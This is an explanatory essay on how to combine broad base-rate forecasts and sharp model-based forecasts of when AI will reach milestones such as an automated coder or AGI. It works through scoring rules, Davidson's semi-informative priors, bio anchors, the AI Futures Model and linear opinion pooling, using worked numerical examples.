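# How to combine broad base-rate forecasts with sharp model-based forecasts of AI progress

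## Two ways to forecast when AI will reach a milestone

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) often concern an arrival date, the date on which AI first meets a stated milestone, such as doing the whole job of a research engineer. A careful forecaster spreads probability over many possible dates and keeps some for "never". The width of that spread depends heavily on the evidence the forecaster starts from. People who ask how long comparable technologies took, or how often comparable breakthroughs happen, usually end up with a range of decades. Those who build an explicit model of computing power, better algorithms and automated research often put most of their probability within a few years.

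Anyone who has to act on such forecasts needs a single probability. Suppose a ministry is deciding whether to set up a regulator that would take five years to build. One forecaster gives a 7% chance that the milestone arrives within those five years, and another gives 90%. The ministry could pick the forecaster it trusts more, or it could average the two forecasts. But averaging the probabilities, the odds, or the dates gives very different answers.

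### The outside view and the inside view

*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) drew the distinction that still underlies the two kinds of forecast. A publisher predicting the sales of a new novel has singular information, about this author and this plot, and distributional or base-rate information, about how novels in general sell. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people rely on singular information even when they have little of it, and that this causes the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take. A building finishes on time only if no delivery is late, no one strikes and the weather holds. If there are ten independent possible delays, each with a 5% chance, the chance of at least one is about 40%, which a planner who considers each delay separately will miss.

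Their remedy was to treat the project as one of many and ask how long such projects usually last. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) calls looking only at the case at hand an "inside view" and traces over-optimistic forecasts to it. The paper also gives the standard illustration (reproduced in *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong). In 1976 Kahneman was on a team writing a school curriculum on decision making. About a year in, every member wrote down how long a complete draft would take, and the answers ran from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had fared from the same stage. The expert said that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert had known this all along, yet had just given an estimate in the same 18-to-30-month range as everyone else.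 The team finished about eight years later.

The curriculum story is a good example, but it is only one, chosen because the outside view won. First-ever technologies also lack the large supply of similar cases that curriculum projects have. Kahneman and Tversky recognized this difficulty. They described some problems as essentially unique, with little or no distributional information to draw on, and one of their examples was the date by which someone would find an effective cure for leukemia. The arrival date of an AI milestone looks much like that. Kahneman and Tversky suggested partly getting around the problem by comparing a different quantity. For example, the costs of two unlike development projects are hard to compare, but the percentages by which they overran their budgets can be compared well enough.

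Muehlhauser (2013), in *Model Combination and Adjustment*, describes a case where the inside view was more accurate. For decades, processors running a single stream of instructions had become faster at a steady rate, through several changes of hardware. An outside view implied that this would continue. An inside view based on energy use and heat implied that the trend would fail around 2005, and it failed in 2004. Muehlhauser concludes that an outside view works best when the comparison cases share a causal structure with the thing to be predicted, and an inside view works best when forecasters understand the causes well and have few parallels. The example is weaker than it looks, though, because a researcher who later went through the chip industry's roadmaps for Muehlhauser reported in the comments finding nobody who had predicted that the trend would stop. The roadmaps had warned of the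 obstacles well in advance, but their targets for processor speed stayed far too optimistic until 2007.

When neither condition holds, experts disagree about what to do. Muehlhauser describes a dispute between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and the economist Robin Hanson. For genuinely new things, Yudkowsky recommends a weak inside view, which means thinking through the causes and drawing only loose conclusions where the arguments are lopsided. Hanson answers that new theories are far too easy to invent, so forecasters should rely on categories that have already proved useful on nearby problems. Yudkowsky also complains that everyone who takes "the" outside view seems to pick a different reference class, meaning the set of past cases for comparison, and so gets a different answer. Forecasts from base rates tend to be broad, but they can be too precise. Yudkowsky's example is a forecast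 that the next major mode of growth would have a doubling time between a month and a year.

A forecaster can combine the two views by starting from either one. Kahneman and Tversky start with the expert's own estimate and move it toward the class average, by an amount that depends on how predictable such outcomes are. Suppose an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, books of its type average 4,000, and the editor would correctly pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time. Predictability is then 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, and the corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies. Kahneman and Tversky noted that no one had systematically tested this procedure. Muehlhauser starts with several outside views, weights them by relevance, and only then adjusts the result using inside knowledge. Muehlhauser also asks people to write "an outside view" instead of "the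 outside view", because "the" obscures the choice of class.

A base-rate forecast of AI progress relies on how often or how fast comparable things have happened, and uses little detail about the case at hand. A structural model calculates an arrival date from inputs such as compute (the amount of computation available), algorithmic progress and automation.

### Describing an uncertain date

Two invented forecasts, one broad and one sharp, will illustrate the ways of merging forecasts with simple numbers. In both, the number of years until arrival is lognormal, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Each forecast is defined by its median *m*, the time by which arrival has a 50% probability, and the standard deviation *s* of the logarithm. The broad forecast has a median of 30 years and an *s* of 1.2, and the sharp forecast has a median of 3 years and an *s* of 0.4. Roughly two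 thirds of the probability lies between *m* ÷ e^*s* and *m* × e^*s*. That range is about 9 to 100 years for the broad forecast, where e^1.2 is about 3.3, and about 2 to 4.5 years for the sharp one, where e^0.4 is about 1.5.

The cumulative probability *F(t)* is the chance that the milestone has arrived by year *t*. For a lognormal it is

F(t) = Φ((ln t − ln m) / s),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve lying below z. For the broad forecast at five years, (1.61 − 3.40) / 1.2 = −1.49, and 6.8% of a bell curve lies below −1.49. A quantile runs the same calculation backwards: the 10% quantile is the date by which the cumulative probability reaches 10%, and the median is the 50% quantile.

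| | Broad forecast | Sharp forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 30 years | 3 years |
| 10% quantile | 6.4 years | 1.8 years |
| 90% quantile | 140 years | 5.0 years |
| Arrival within 2 years | 1.2% | 15.5% |
| Arrival within 5 years | 6.8% | 89.9% |
| Arrival within 10 years | 18.0% | 99.9% |
| Arrival within 20 years | 36.8% | over 99.99% |
| Arrival within 50 years | 66.5% | over 99.99% |

Neither forecast assigns any probability to the milestone never being reached, though real forecasts should. The curriculum expert's recollections imply a 40% chance of never finishing and a 60% chance of finishing in seven to ten years. A forecast that puts more than half its probability on "never" has no median date.

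The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. The broad forecast gives a 6.8% chance that AI reaches the milestone within five years, so its odds are 0.068 / 0.932, or about 1 to 14. The sharp forecast's odds are about 9 to 1. The natural logarithms of these odds, called log odds, are −2.6 and +2.2. An even chance has log odds of zero. Near certainty, a small change in probability makes a large change in log odds. For example, going from 90% to 99% raises the log odds by 2.4, slightly more than going from 50% to 90% does.

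Survival, 1 − *F(t)*, is the probability that the milestone has not arrived by time *t*. The hazard for year *k* is the probability that it arrives in that year if it has not arrived before, (F(k) − F(k − 1)) / (1 − F(k − 1)). The sharp forecast puts only 14% on the fifth year, but only 24% of its probability remains at the end of year four, so its hazard for year five is 57%. The broad forecast's hazard for that year is 2.2%.

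### Calibration, sharpness and scores

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, define two qualities of a forecast. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and outcomes, so about a fifth of the events a calibrated forecaster puts at 20% occur. Sharpness is how concentrated a forecast is, regardless of outcomes. They recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated. In their simulation, each day's outcome is that day's underlying state plus noise. An ideal forecaster sees the state and issues a bell curve with standard deviation 1. A second forecaster ignores the state and issues the long-run distribution every day, with standard deviation 1.41. Both are calibrated, but the ideal forecaster's forecasts are more useful because they are sharper. A good base-rate forecast resembles the second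 forecaster's.

We can't tell from its own numbers whether the sharp forecast in the table is calibrated. A single milestone arrives only once, so a check needs many forecasts by the same person or method. Kahneman and Tversky reported that when people gave ranges they were 98% sure contained the true value, the truth typically fell outside more than 25% of the time. Weather forecasters predicting the next day's temperature did not have this problem, which Kahneman and Tversky attributed to repetition and prompt feedback. People forecasting AI milestones get little of either. For a suspiciously narrow range, Kahneman and Tversky advised settling somewhere between it and the range for the reference class, but they left open how far to move. For the invented pair, that would place the 90% quantile anywhere from 5 to 140 years.

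A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The Brier score for a yes-or-no question is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. The log score is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so higher is better. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, point out that the literature uses both sign conventions, so it helps to check whether higher or lower is better before comparing tables. They also note that the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and that Metaculus, another forecasting site, uses the log score.

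Both rules are proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) shows that an obvious alternative, scoring a forecast by the probability it gave to the actual outcome, is not proper. Under that rule, a forecaster who believes 70% expects a score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 for reporting 70% and 0.70 for claiming certainty. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty is 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for claiming certainty.

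Here is how the invented pair would score on two questions, arrival within five years and arrival within ten:

| Outcome | Broad, Brier | Sharp, Brier | Broad, log | Sharp, log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives within 5 years | 0.87 | 0.01 | −2.69 | −0.11 |
| Does not arrive within 5 years | 0.005 | 0.81 | −0.07 | −2.29 |
| Does not arrive within 10 years | 0.03 | 0.997 | −0.20 | −6.64 |

The Brier score cannot exceed 1, so it penalises the sharp forecast only slightly more for its second failure than for its first. The log score's penalty has no limit and is severe by year ten. This difference matters when the scores are used to rank forecasters. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that two proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently no matter how much data there is, so the choice of rule is partly a judgement about how bad it is to be confidently wrong.

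When the exact arrival date is known, the log score is the log of the forecast's probability density (probability per year) at that date. If the milestone arrived exactly three years from now, the densities would be 0.33 per year for the sharp forecast and 0.018 for the broad one, giving log scores of −1.1 and −4.0. If the milestone has not arrived by the time of scoring, the score should be the log of the survival probability, which is the probability the forecast gave to the milestone arriving later than that. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) explains this rule.

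They also show that scoring only the events that have already happened can favor a biased forecaster. They simulated 10,000 products with random times to failure and several forecasters, two of whom had identical information. One used it correctly, and the other systematically predicted failure too early. After four months, only about 21% of the products had failed. Scoring those alone made the too-early forecaster look better, with an average penalty of 0.237 against 0.315. When the scores at six and twelve months included the products still working, the correct forecaster came out ahead. Grading AI forecasts only on the milestones AI has already reached makes the same mistake and favors forecasters who predict dates that are too early.

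Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) explain in *Combining Predictive Distributions* that, in theory, it is best to pool the evidence behind the forecasts and make a new forecast from all of it. That is rarely possible, because the evidence is too bulky or confidential, or because experts cannot say exactly what their judgement rests on. Forecasters usually provide a distribution, and people combine these distributions, most often with a weighted average of probabilities called the linear pool. The main alternatives are the logarithmic pool, which averages log odds for a yes-or-no question, and averages of dates or of yearly hazards.

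## Why base rates give wide ranges and models give narrow ones

A base-rate method usually treats the waiting time itself as uncertain, perhaps by a factor of ten or more. A structural model instead treats some quantity as uncertain, such as the computation needed to train a capable enough system, and calculates when a growing supply will reach it. If the supply grows exponentially, even a tenfold error in that quantity may shift the date by only a few years.

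### Counting failed years

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives the fullest base-rate treatment of AI. It forecasts artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human at no greater cost. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the usual founding date of AI research, and has since learned only how much effort went into the field each year and that nobody has built AGI.

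The starting point is Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of something that has not happened yet. After *n* failures in *n* tries, the rule puts the chance of success on the next try at 1/(n + 2). With one try a year from 1956 to 2020, the chance of AGI is 1/66 for the following year and about 20% by the end of 2036. Davidson rejects this answer because the same rule, applied in 1956, would have given a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. The result also depends on the arbitrary length of a try. That ten-year figure is 99% with monthly tries and 83% with two-year tries.

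Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first year, the first-trial probability, and write it as 1/*N*. In the simplest version, the chance of success in the next year after *n* failed years is 1/(N + n), so the chance of failure is (N + n − 1)/(N + n). To find the chance of failing *m* years in a row, multiply *m* such fractions together. Each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves

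P(no success in the next m years) = (N + n − 1) / (N + n + m − 1)

P(success within m years) = m / (N + n + m − 1).

Davidson's central choice is N = 300. With 64 failed years up to 2020 and 16 years to go until the end of 2036, the formula gives 16/379, or 4.2%, the figure in Davidson's own table. (Laplace's rule is the case N = 2, and 16/81 gives its 20%.)

The 64 years without AGI lower this result only slightly. If we ignored them, the formula would give 16/315, or 5.1%. Someone who always expected AGI to be hard learns little from those years, so Davidson argues that a very low forecast for 2036 has to come from a belief, held before research began, that AGI would take many centuries.

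### How the choices move the answer

Davidson tried four reference classes for estimating *N*. The one Davidson considers most relevant is ambitious technology that a serious research field set out to build. Eleven successful examples took a median of 75 years, but that list leaves out the failures. Davidson's conservative reading is therefore a 25% chance within a century, which gives an *N* of about 300. An optimistic reading, 50% within fifty years, gives about 50. The second class is notable open conjectures in mathematics, which are resolved at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year. The third is technologies that transformed working life, whose rarity suggests a rate below 1 in 130. The fourth is a check against implausibly high rates. If research fields are now pursuing ten transformative technologies, and nobody expects even one of them in the next decade, the yearly chance for each should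 be below 1 in 100.

Davidson calls all four arguments weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from the resulting numbers by a factor of three or more. The start date matters too. Counting from 2000, around when computing power comparable to a human brain became affordable, erases most of the failures. Counting from 1650, when philosophers began trying to describe thought as a system of symbols, adds three centuries of them. The formula reproduces all of Davidson's results for the chance of AGI by the end of 2036:

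| First-trial probability | Counting from 2000 | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 1650 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 19% | 12% | 3.7% |
| 1/100 | 12% | 8.9% | 3.3% |
| 1/300 | 4.8% | 4.2% | 2.3% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

The start date makes a large difference only to someone who began as an optimist. At 1/1000 it hardly matters.

A trial can also be an amount of effort instead of a year, such as a 1% increase in all the research ever done on AI. A fast-growing field fits more of these trials into each year. Davidson treats 4.3% a year, the average growth of US research, as normal and assumes AI research grows about 11% a year. Each calendar year of AI research therefore counts as roughly two and a half ordinary ones, so the 64 past years become about 159 and the next 16 become about 40. The formula gives 40/498, or 8%, twice the calendar-year answer. If a trial is instead a 1%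 increase in the computation used for the largest training run, the forecast depends on future spending. With the other settings at their central values, Davidson gets 7% if the largest run in 2036 costs $100 million and 13% if it costs $100 billion.

Davidson finally mixed the three definitions of a trial in equal parts, with a 10% weight on AGI being impossible. The result was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Combinations of inputs that Davidson regarded as extreme but defensible gave anything from 1% to 18% by 2036. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated summary by a research group that tracks trends in AI, stresses how heavily all this leans on the choice of reference classes. (The summary gives 4% as the first-trial probability. That is a slip, since 4% is the resulting chance by 2036.)

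### Where the long tail comes from

With *N* = 300 and 64 failures, the formula gives a probability of 10% about 40 years after 2020, 50% after 363 years and 90% after roughly 3,270 years. The 90% quantile is 81 times the 10% quantile, and this ratio is the same for any *N* and *n*. For the invented broad forecast, which has a median of 30 years, the ratio is only about 22.

Even a forecaster who knew the yearly hazard exactly would face a ratio of about 22, because a small fixed chance each year still leaves the date uncertain. The remaining width comes from not knowing the hazard. Each year without success suggests the task is harder than it looked, so the estimated hazard falls. It is 1/364 for 2021 and would be 1/464 after another century of failure. As a result, the probability that AGI has still not arrived eventually shrinks only in proportion to 1 over the elapsed time, far more slowly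 than the exponential decline under a known hazard.

The forecaster also chooses how fast the hazard falls. Davidson controls this with the number of virtual successes, *v*, which measures how firmly the forecaster holds the initial estimate. The chance for the next year is 1/(N + n/v), and Davidson favors values of *v* between 0.5 and 1. Lowering *v* from 1 to 0.5 reduces the central estimate for 2036 only from 4.2% to 3.6%, but it raises the ratio of the 90% quantile to the 10% quantile from 81 to about 420. So two forecasters can agree closely about the next decade and still disagree widely about the tail.

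Using several reference classes at once also fattens the tail, because each failure shifts weight toward the more pessimistic classes. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 gave equal weight to first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000. After 64 failures, Bayes' rule gives 7% of the weight to 1/10 and 56% to 1/1000. This reweighting lowers the forecast for 2036 from 9.5% to 5.4%.

The method deliberately leaves out evidence about how close AI systems are to AGI, which Davidson says is the most important evidence for some people. In 2021 Davidson thought this omission made the forecast too high for the next few years, because the systems of the time were so far from AGI. Davidson suggested assuming that AGI would not arrive before the end of 2025, which lowered the central estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. The omission can also make the forecast too low. At the end of 2026, with 70 failed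 years and ten to go, the simple formula gives 10/379, or 2.6%. The chance has fallen since 2021 because six more years have passed without AGI, and the calculation ignores what AI systems learned to do in those years.

Another base-rate approach draws on the economist Robin Hanson's study of how often the world economy has shifted to a much faster mode of growth, and how many times output doubled between shifts. A forecaster can turn this into a distribution for the number of doublings before the next shift, and then into dates. Epoch AI, in a review of timeline forecasts, put the result at 8% by 2050 and 21% by 2100, close to Davidson's 11% and 20%. There have been so few shifts that the forecaster is largely free to choose the shape of the distribution, and a fat-tailed one gives much longer waits. The approach also needs an inside-view estimate of the probability that AI will cause the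 next shift.

### Models that compute the date

Most structural models of AI progress share a simple core. Some quantity must reach a required level, it now stands at a lower level, and it grows at some rate. The time until arrival is then

t = log(required level / current level) / growth rate,

where the growth rate is measured on the same logarithmic scale. Forecasters often measure it in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, per year.

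The "biological anchors" report, which Ajeya Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2020, set the pattern for model-based forecasts. Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system, and used biology to estimate a range. A human brain may perform about 10^15 operations per second, and thirty years contain about 10^9 seconds, so learning over a human lifetime uses roughly 10^24 operations. Cotra estimated that all the nervous systems of all the animals in our evolutionary history performed up to 10^52. Intermediate anchors start from the number of parameters in a brain-sized network. Cotra then projected how much computation developers could afford for the largest training run, given cheaper hardware, better algorithms and bigger budgets. The probability that transformative AI arrives by a given year is the share of the distribution of required computation that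 lies below what developers could afford that year.

Epoch AI put the three forecasts side by side, interpolating some of the figures:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | 10% quantile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's priors | 6% | 11% | 20% | 2044 | after 2100 |
| Growth-mode shifts | 3% | 8% | 21% | 2042 | after 2100 |
| Bio anchors | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2031 | 2052 |

Bio anchors gives a fairly wide forecast because its estimates of the computation needed to train transformative AI span 28 orders of magnitude, and even fast growth in computation takes decades to cover that range. But its median date falls within this century, unlike those of the base-rate forecasts. Epoch's staff gave it half of their total weight among the models, and Cotra's median later moved to 2040.

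Epoch released its own model, the Direct Approach, in May 2023. It works like bio anchors but takes the required computation from scaling laws, the measured relationships between training computation and a model's prediction errors. Roughly, it extrapolates those errors to the point where a model's output over a long stretch of work would be hard to tell from a human's. With Epoch's default inputs, which extrapolate past trends, the median arrival year was 2036. Epoch said these outputs were not its staff's all-things-considered view.

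### The AI Futures Model and its three anchors

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, maintains a more detailed model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025). Its central milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the model, training computation and better algorithms combine into "effective compute". More effective compute makes AI systems more capable, so they automate more of the coding in AI research, which speeds up algorithmic progress and raises effective compute further. Later stages cover AI systems that choose research directions as well as the best humans do, and then superintelligence. The group runs the model many times with parameter values drawn at random from ranges, and the spread of the resulting dates is the forecast. Only some of the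 ranges are based on data, and the rest are intuitive guesses.

No one can observe how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, so the modelers have to infer it. Until the summer of 2026 they used the time horizon measured by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of software task, in hours of human expert work, that a system completes at a given success rate. The modelers extrapolated the trend and guessed which horizon would amount to an Automated Coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method has "huge weaknesses". It is unclear which horizon would be enough, or whether any finite one would, and people disagree strongly about whether the trend should speed up.

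In August 2026 they therefore added two more anchors. For the first, revenue, they fit the leading AI company's annual revenue to a general index of AI capability, find that revenue has risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and guess the revenue of a company that has just built an Automated Coder. The second, which they prefer, is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies (an uplift of 2 means engineers work twice as fast). They assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially.

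A simplified version of the uplift anchor shows why such forecasts are narrow. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months for uplift minus one, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus one must then go from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the milestone arrives in May 2028. The evidence on present uplift is poor. METR's study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considered too low, while Anthropic's employees estimated about 4 in an internal survey. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 moves arrival to May 2029, and starting from 4 moves it to September 2027. These two starting points differ by a factor of 15 in uplift minus one, but the dates are only about 20 months apart because a factor of 15 is less than four doublings.

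In the base-rate formula, by contrast, changing *N* from 100 to 1000 moves the median from 163 years after 2020 to 1,063.

Each of the three modelers weighted the anchors and then adjusted the model's output. Their final forecasts for the Automated Coder in August 2026 were:

| | 10% quantile | Median | 90% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
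| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's forecast is close in shape to the hypothetical sharp forecast. The other two have much longer tails, partly because Halstead and Lifland lengthened them by hand to allow for flaws in the model.

### Uncertain parameters, a fixed form

Random draws account for uncertainty about a model's parameters but not about its equations. In the simple uplift extrapolation, no choice of doubling time or threshold makes growth stop at an uplift of five, so even ten thousand runs will not produce a plateau. A plateau might be unlikely, but the formula sets its probability to zero without any assessment of the evidence.

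Changes in model structure have moved these forecasts by years. When the AI Futures Project rebuilt its model in December 2025, the median date for full coding automation moved three to five years later. The group attributed more of that shift to better modeling, chiefly of how AI speeds up AI research, than to new evidence. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028. Together, the two revisions spanned about as many years as Kokotajlo's 80% range.

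The errors can go in either direction. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in November that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, they had given this less than a 4% chance even in their most aggressive distribution. They considered wrong parameters and wrong equations as explanations but could not settle on one.

Kokotajlo was somewhat reassured that the three anchors, each with its own guessed parameters, gave nearly the same date. I would expect agreement among three independent models to be more reassuring.

 

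The three anchors differ only in how they set the effective compute that an Automated Coder needs. They share everything else, including the projections of computing power and the feedback from automated research, so if those parts are wrong, all three dates are too.

Base-rate methods have a fixed form too. Davidson assumes a constant chance of success on every trial, which is plainly false. Davidson also tested alternatives in which AGI requires several separate achievements or a sequence of steps. In these, the yearly chance starts very low, rises and then slowly declines, but after about fifty years it is within a factor of two of the simple model's. Davidson concluded that the inputs affect the results more than the form does, but granted that the argument was not conclusive. The fixed form is also less of a problem here because it already leaves a lot of probability on very late dates.

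### The same forecasters, asked two ways

A 2022 tournament provides a rare measurement of how much people doubt a structural model's form. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, brought together 80 superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) and 89 experts. About two thirds of the experts who answered the relevant questions specialized in AI or in existential risk generally. Over four months, participants forecast many quantities, including two inputs to the Direct Approach: spending on the largest AI training run and the pace of algorithmic progress.

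Hadshar, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, put the participants' median forecasts into Epoch's model and left its other inputs alone:

| | Epoch's defaults | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress (orders of magnitude per year) | 0.21–0.65 | 0.09–0.20 | 0.15–0.23 |
| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Yearly growth in that cost | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
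| Median arrival year | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Transformative AI by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
| Transformative AI by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Transformative AI by 2100 | 80% | 66% | 74% |

Growth in spending made the most difference, followed by algorithmic progress. In orders of magnitude, the superforecasters' rates for the two add up to between a quarter and a third of Epoch's, before counting cheaper hardware. This moved the median 29 years later.

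A survey after the tournament asked the participants directly for the probability of transformative AI by 2070. The superforecasters' median answer was 3.75%, while the model gave 53% when run with their inputs. The experts' median answer was 16%, while the model gave 65% with theirs. Disagreement about spending and algorithms therefore explains less than a third of the gap between the superforecasters and Epoch. Replacing Epoch's inputs with the superforecasters' lowered the model's 2070 probability from 76% to 53%, and the superforecasters' own estimate was another 49 points lower.

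The size of that gap limits how much they could have trusted the model. Suppose a forecaster thinks the model is right with probability *w*, and that if it is right, the chance by 2070 is 53%. The overall forecast must then be at least 0.53 × *w*, even if the chance is zero when the model is wrong. So if the forecast is 3.75%, *w* can be at most about 7%. For the experts, the limit is 16/65, or about 25%. The output of a model built on the participants' inputs does not include this doubt about whether the model is right.

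The comparison is rough for several reasons. Hadshar had to infer the growth rates from forecasts for particular years, used 90% ranges where Epoch used 80% ranges, and averaged five runs of the model because its output varies between runs. The participants finished forecasting in October 2022, before some of the research behind Epoch's inputs appeared. Their direct answers are not very reliable either. During the tournament, the same superforecasters gave a median of 2.75% for the same event by 2100, lower than the 3.75% they gave for 2070 in the survey.

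Part of the gap may also come from comparing two different events. The survey defined transformative AI as a year in which world output exceeds its previous record by more than 15%, while the model estimates when someone could afford to train a sufficiently capable system. Economic growth could lag well behind the technology or never reach 15%. The comparison does not show who was right, but it does show that forecasters can accept a model's inputs and still reject its output.

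### Matching the event and the conditions

Pooling forecasts assumes that they concern the same event. The invented broad and sharp forecasts were designed to, but real ones rarely do. Epoch AI warned that the forecasts in its review used different definitions of AGI and transformative AI. Averaging a forecast for the Automated Coder with one for 15% economic growth does not give a forecast of either event.

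A recent expert forecast shows how much work the matching can take. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts collected in April and May 2026 from the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Here AGI means a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The experts forecast when more than half of the panelists would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it does, a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

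It would be a mistake to take 2050 as the panel's median date, because that date assumes arrival before 2100. Multiplying each conditional probability by 0.8 gives the unconditional ones:

| By | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall probability reaches 50% halfway between 2050 and 2065, so the unconditional median is near 2057. This estimate is approximate because it uses linear interpolation and multiplies medians that may come from different people.

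In August, Lifland and colleagues specified that their AI Futures forecasts are for a world where AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible and no government slows it down. In their November update, they assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown, and all of them expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. The LEAP question has no such condition, so its answers should already include the chance of regulation, war or a voluntary pause.

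Turning a forecast that assumes no slowdown into an unconditional one also requires estimating how likely a slowdown is and what the forecast would be if one happened. Kokotajlo's August forecast gave a 90% chance of an Automated Coder by April 2030 at full speed. If, for illustration, a slowdown has a 30% chance and would cut that figure to 40%, the unconditional probability is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 75%. Someone who pooled the original 90% with an unconditional forecast would mistake the 15-point difference for a disagreement about technology.

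The forecasts also need to be converted to the same milestone. An Automated Coder replaces one profession at one company, while LEAP's AGI must outperform good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation and convince half of a panel that it does. Lifland's August median for the coder was January 2030, about 27 years before LEAP's unconditional median for AGI. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 60% chance that superintelligence, a higher bar than LEAP's AGI, would follow the coder within three years. On that view, converting the coder forecast to LEAP's AGI adds only a few years, plus however long the panel takes to agree. Unless Lifland also expects a decades-long slowdown, most of the 27-year gap is disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

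## Averaging the probabilities

For the broad and sharp forecasts, with a weight *w* on the sharp one, the linear pool puts the chance that AI reaches the milestone by year *t* at

F_pool(t) = w × F_sharp(t) + (1 − w) × F_broad(t).

The weights are never negative and add up to one. With equal weights, the ministry planning a five-year regulator would combine 7% and 90% into 48%. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, trace this linear pooling to Stone's *The Opinion Pool* (1961), or even to Laplace. Davidson's final mixture of three forecasts was also a linear pool.

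### Weights as chances of being right

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. The figure is really the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Write X for the event and A for "the argument is sound". By the law of total probability,

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

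Suppose the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The overall probability is then just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw.

The same correction applies to probabilities near 100%. The sharp forecast gives a 0.13% chance that the milestone will still be unreached after ten years, and the broad forecast gives 82%. A forecaster who is 90% sure of the model, and would otherwise believe the broad forecast, should put the chance at 0.9 × 0.13% + 0.1 × 82%, or 8.3%. This is a linear pool with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and the result is over sixty times the sharp forecast's figure.

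The rule follows from the law of total probability if exactly one forecast's assumptions hold and each forecast gives the right probabilities when its own assumptions hold. Each forecast's weight is the chance that its assumptions hold. Ord and colleagues estimate this weight by multiplying the chances that the background theory is adequate, that the model is adequate given the theory, and that the calculations are correct. "Adequate" means close enough to reality for the purpose. If these chances are 80%, 70% and 95%, the weight is about 53%.

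The "exactly one" condition is strong because both forecasts can easily be wrong. Suppose each forecast has a 40% chance of being right, with a 20% chance that neither is, and let *q* be the chance of arrival within five years if neither is right. The overall chance is 0.4 × 89.9% + 0.4 × 6.8% + 0.2 × *q*, which lies between 39% and 59% depending on *q*. Pooling only the two forecasts gives 48%, which assumes that *q* is also 48%. Anyone with an informed estimate of *q* should add it as a third forecast.

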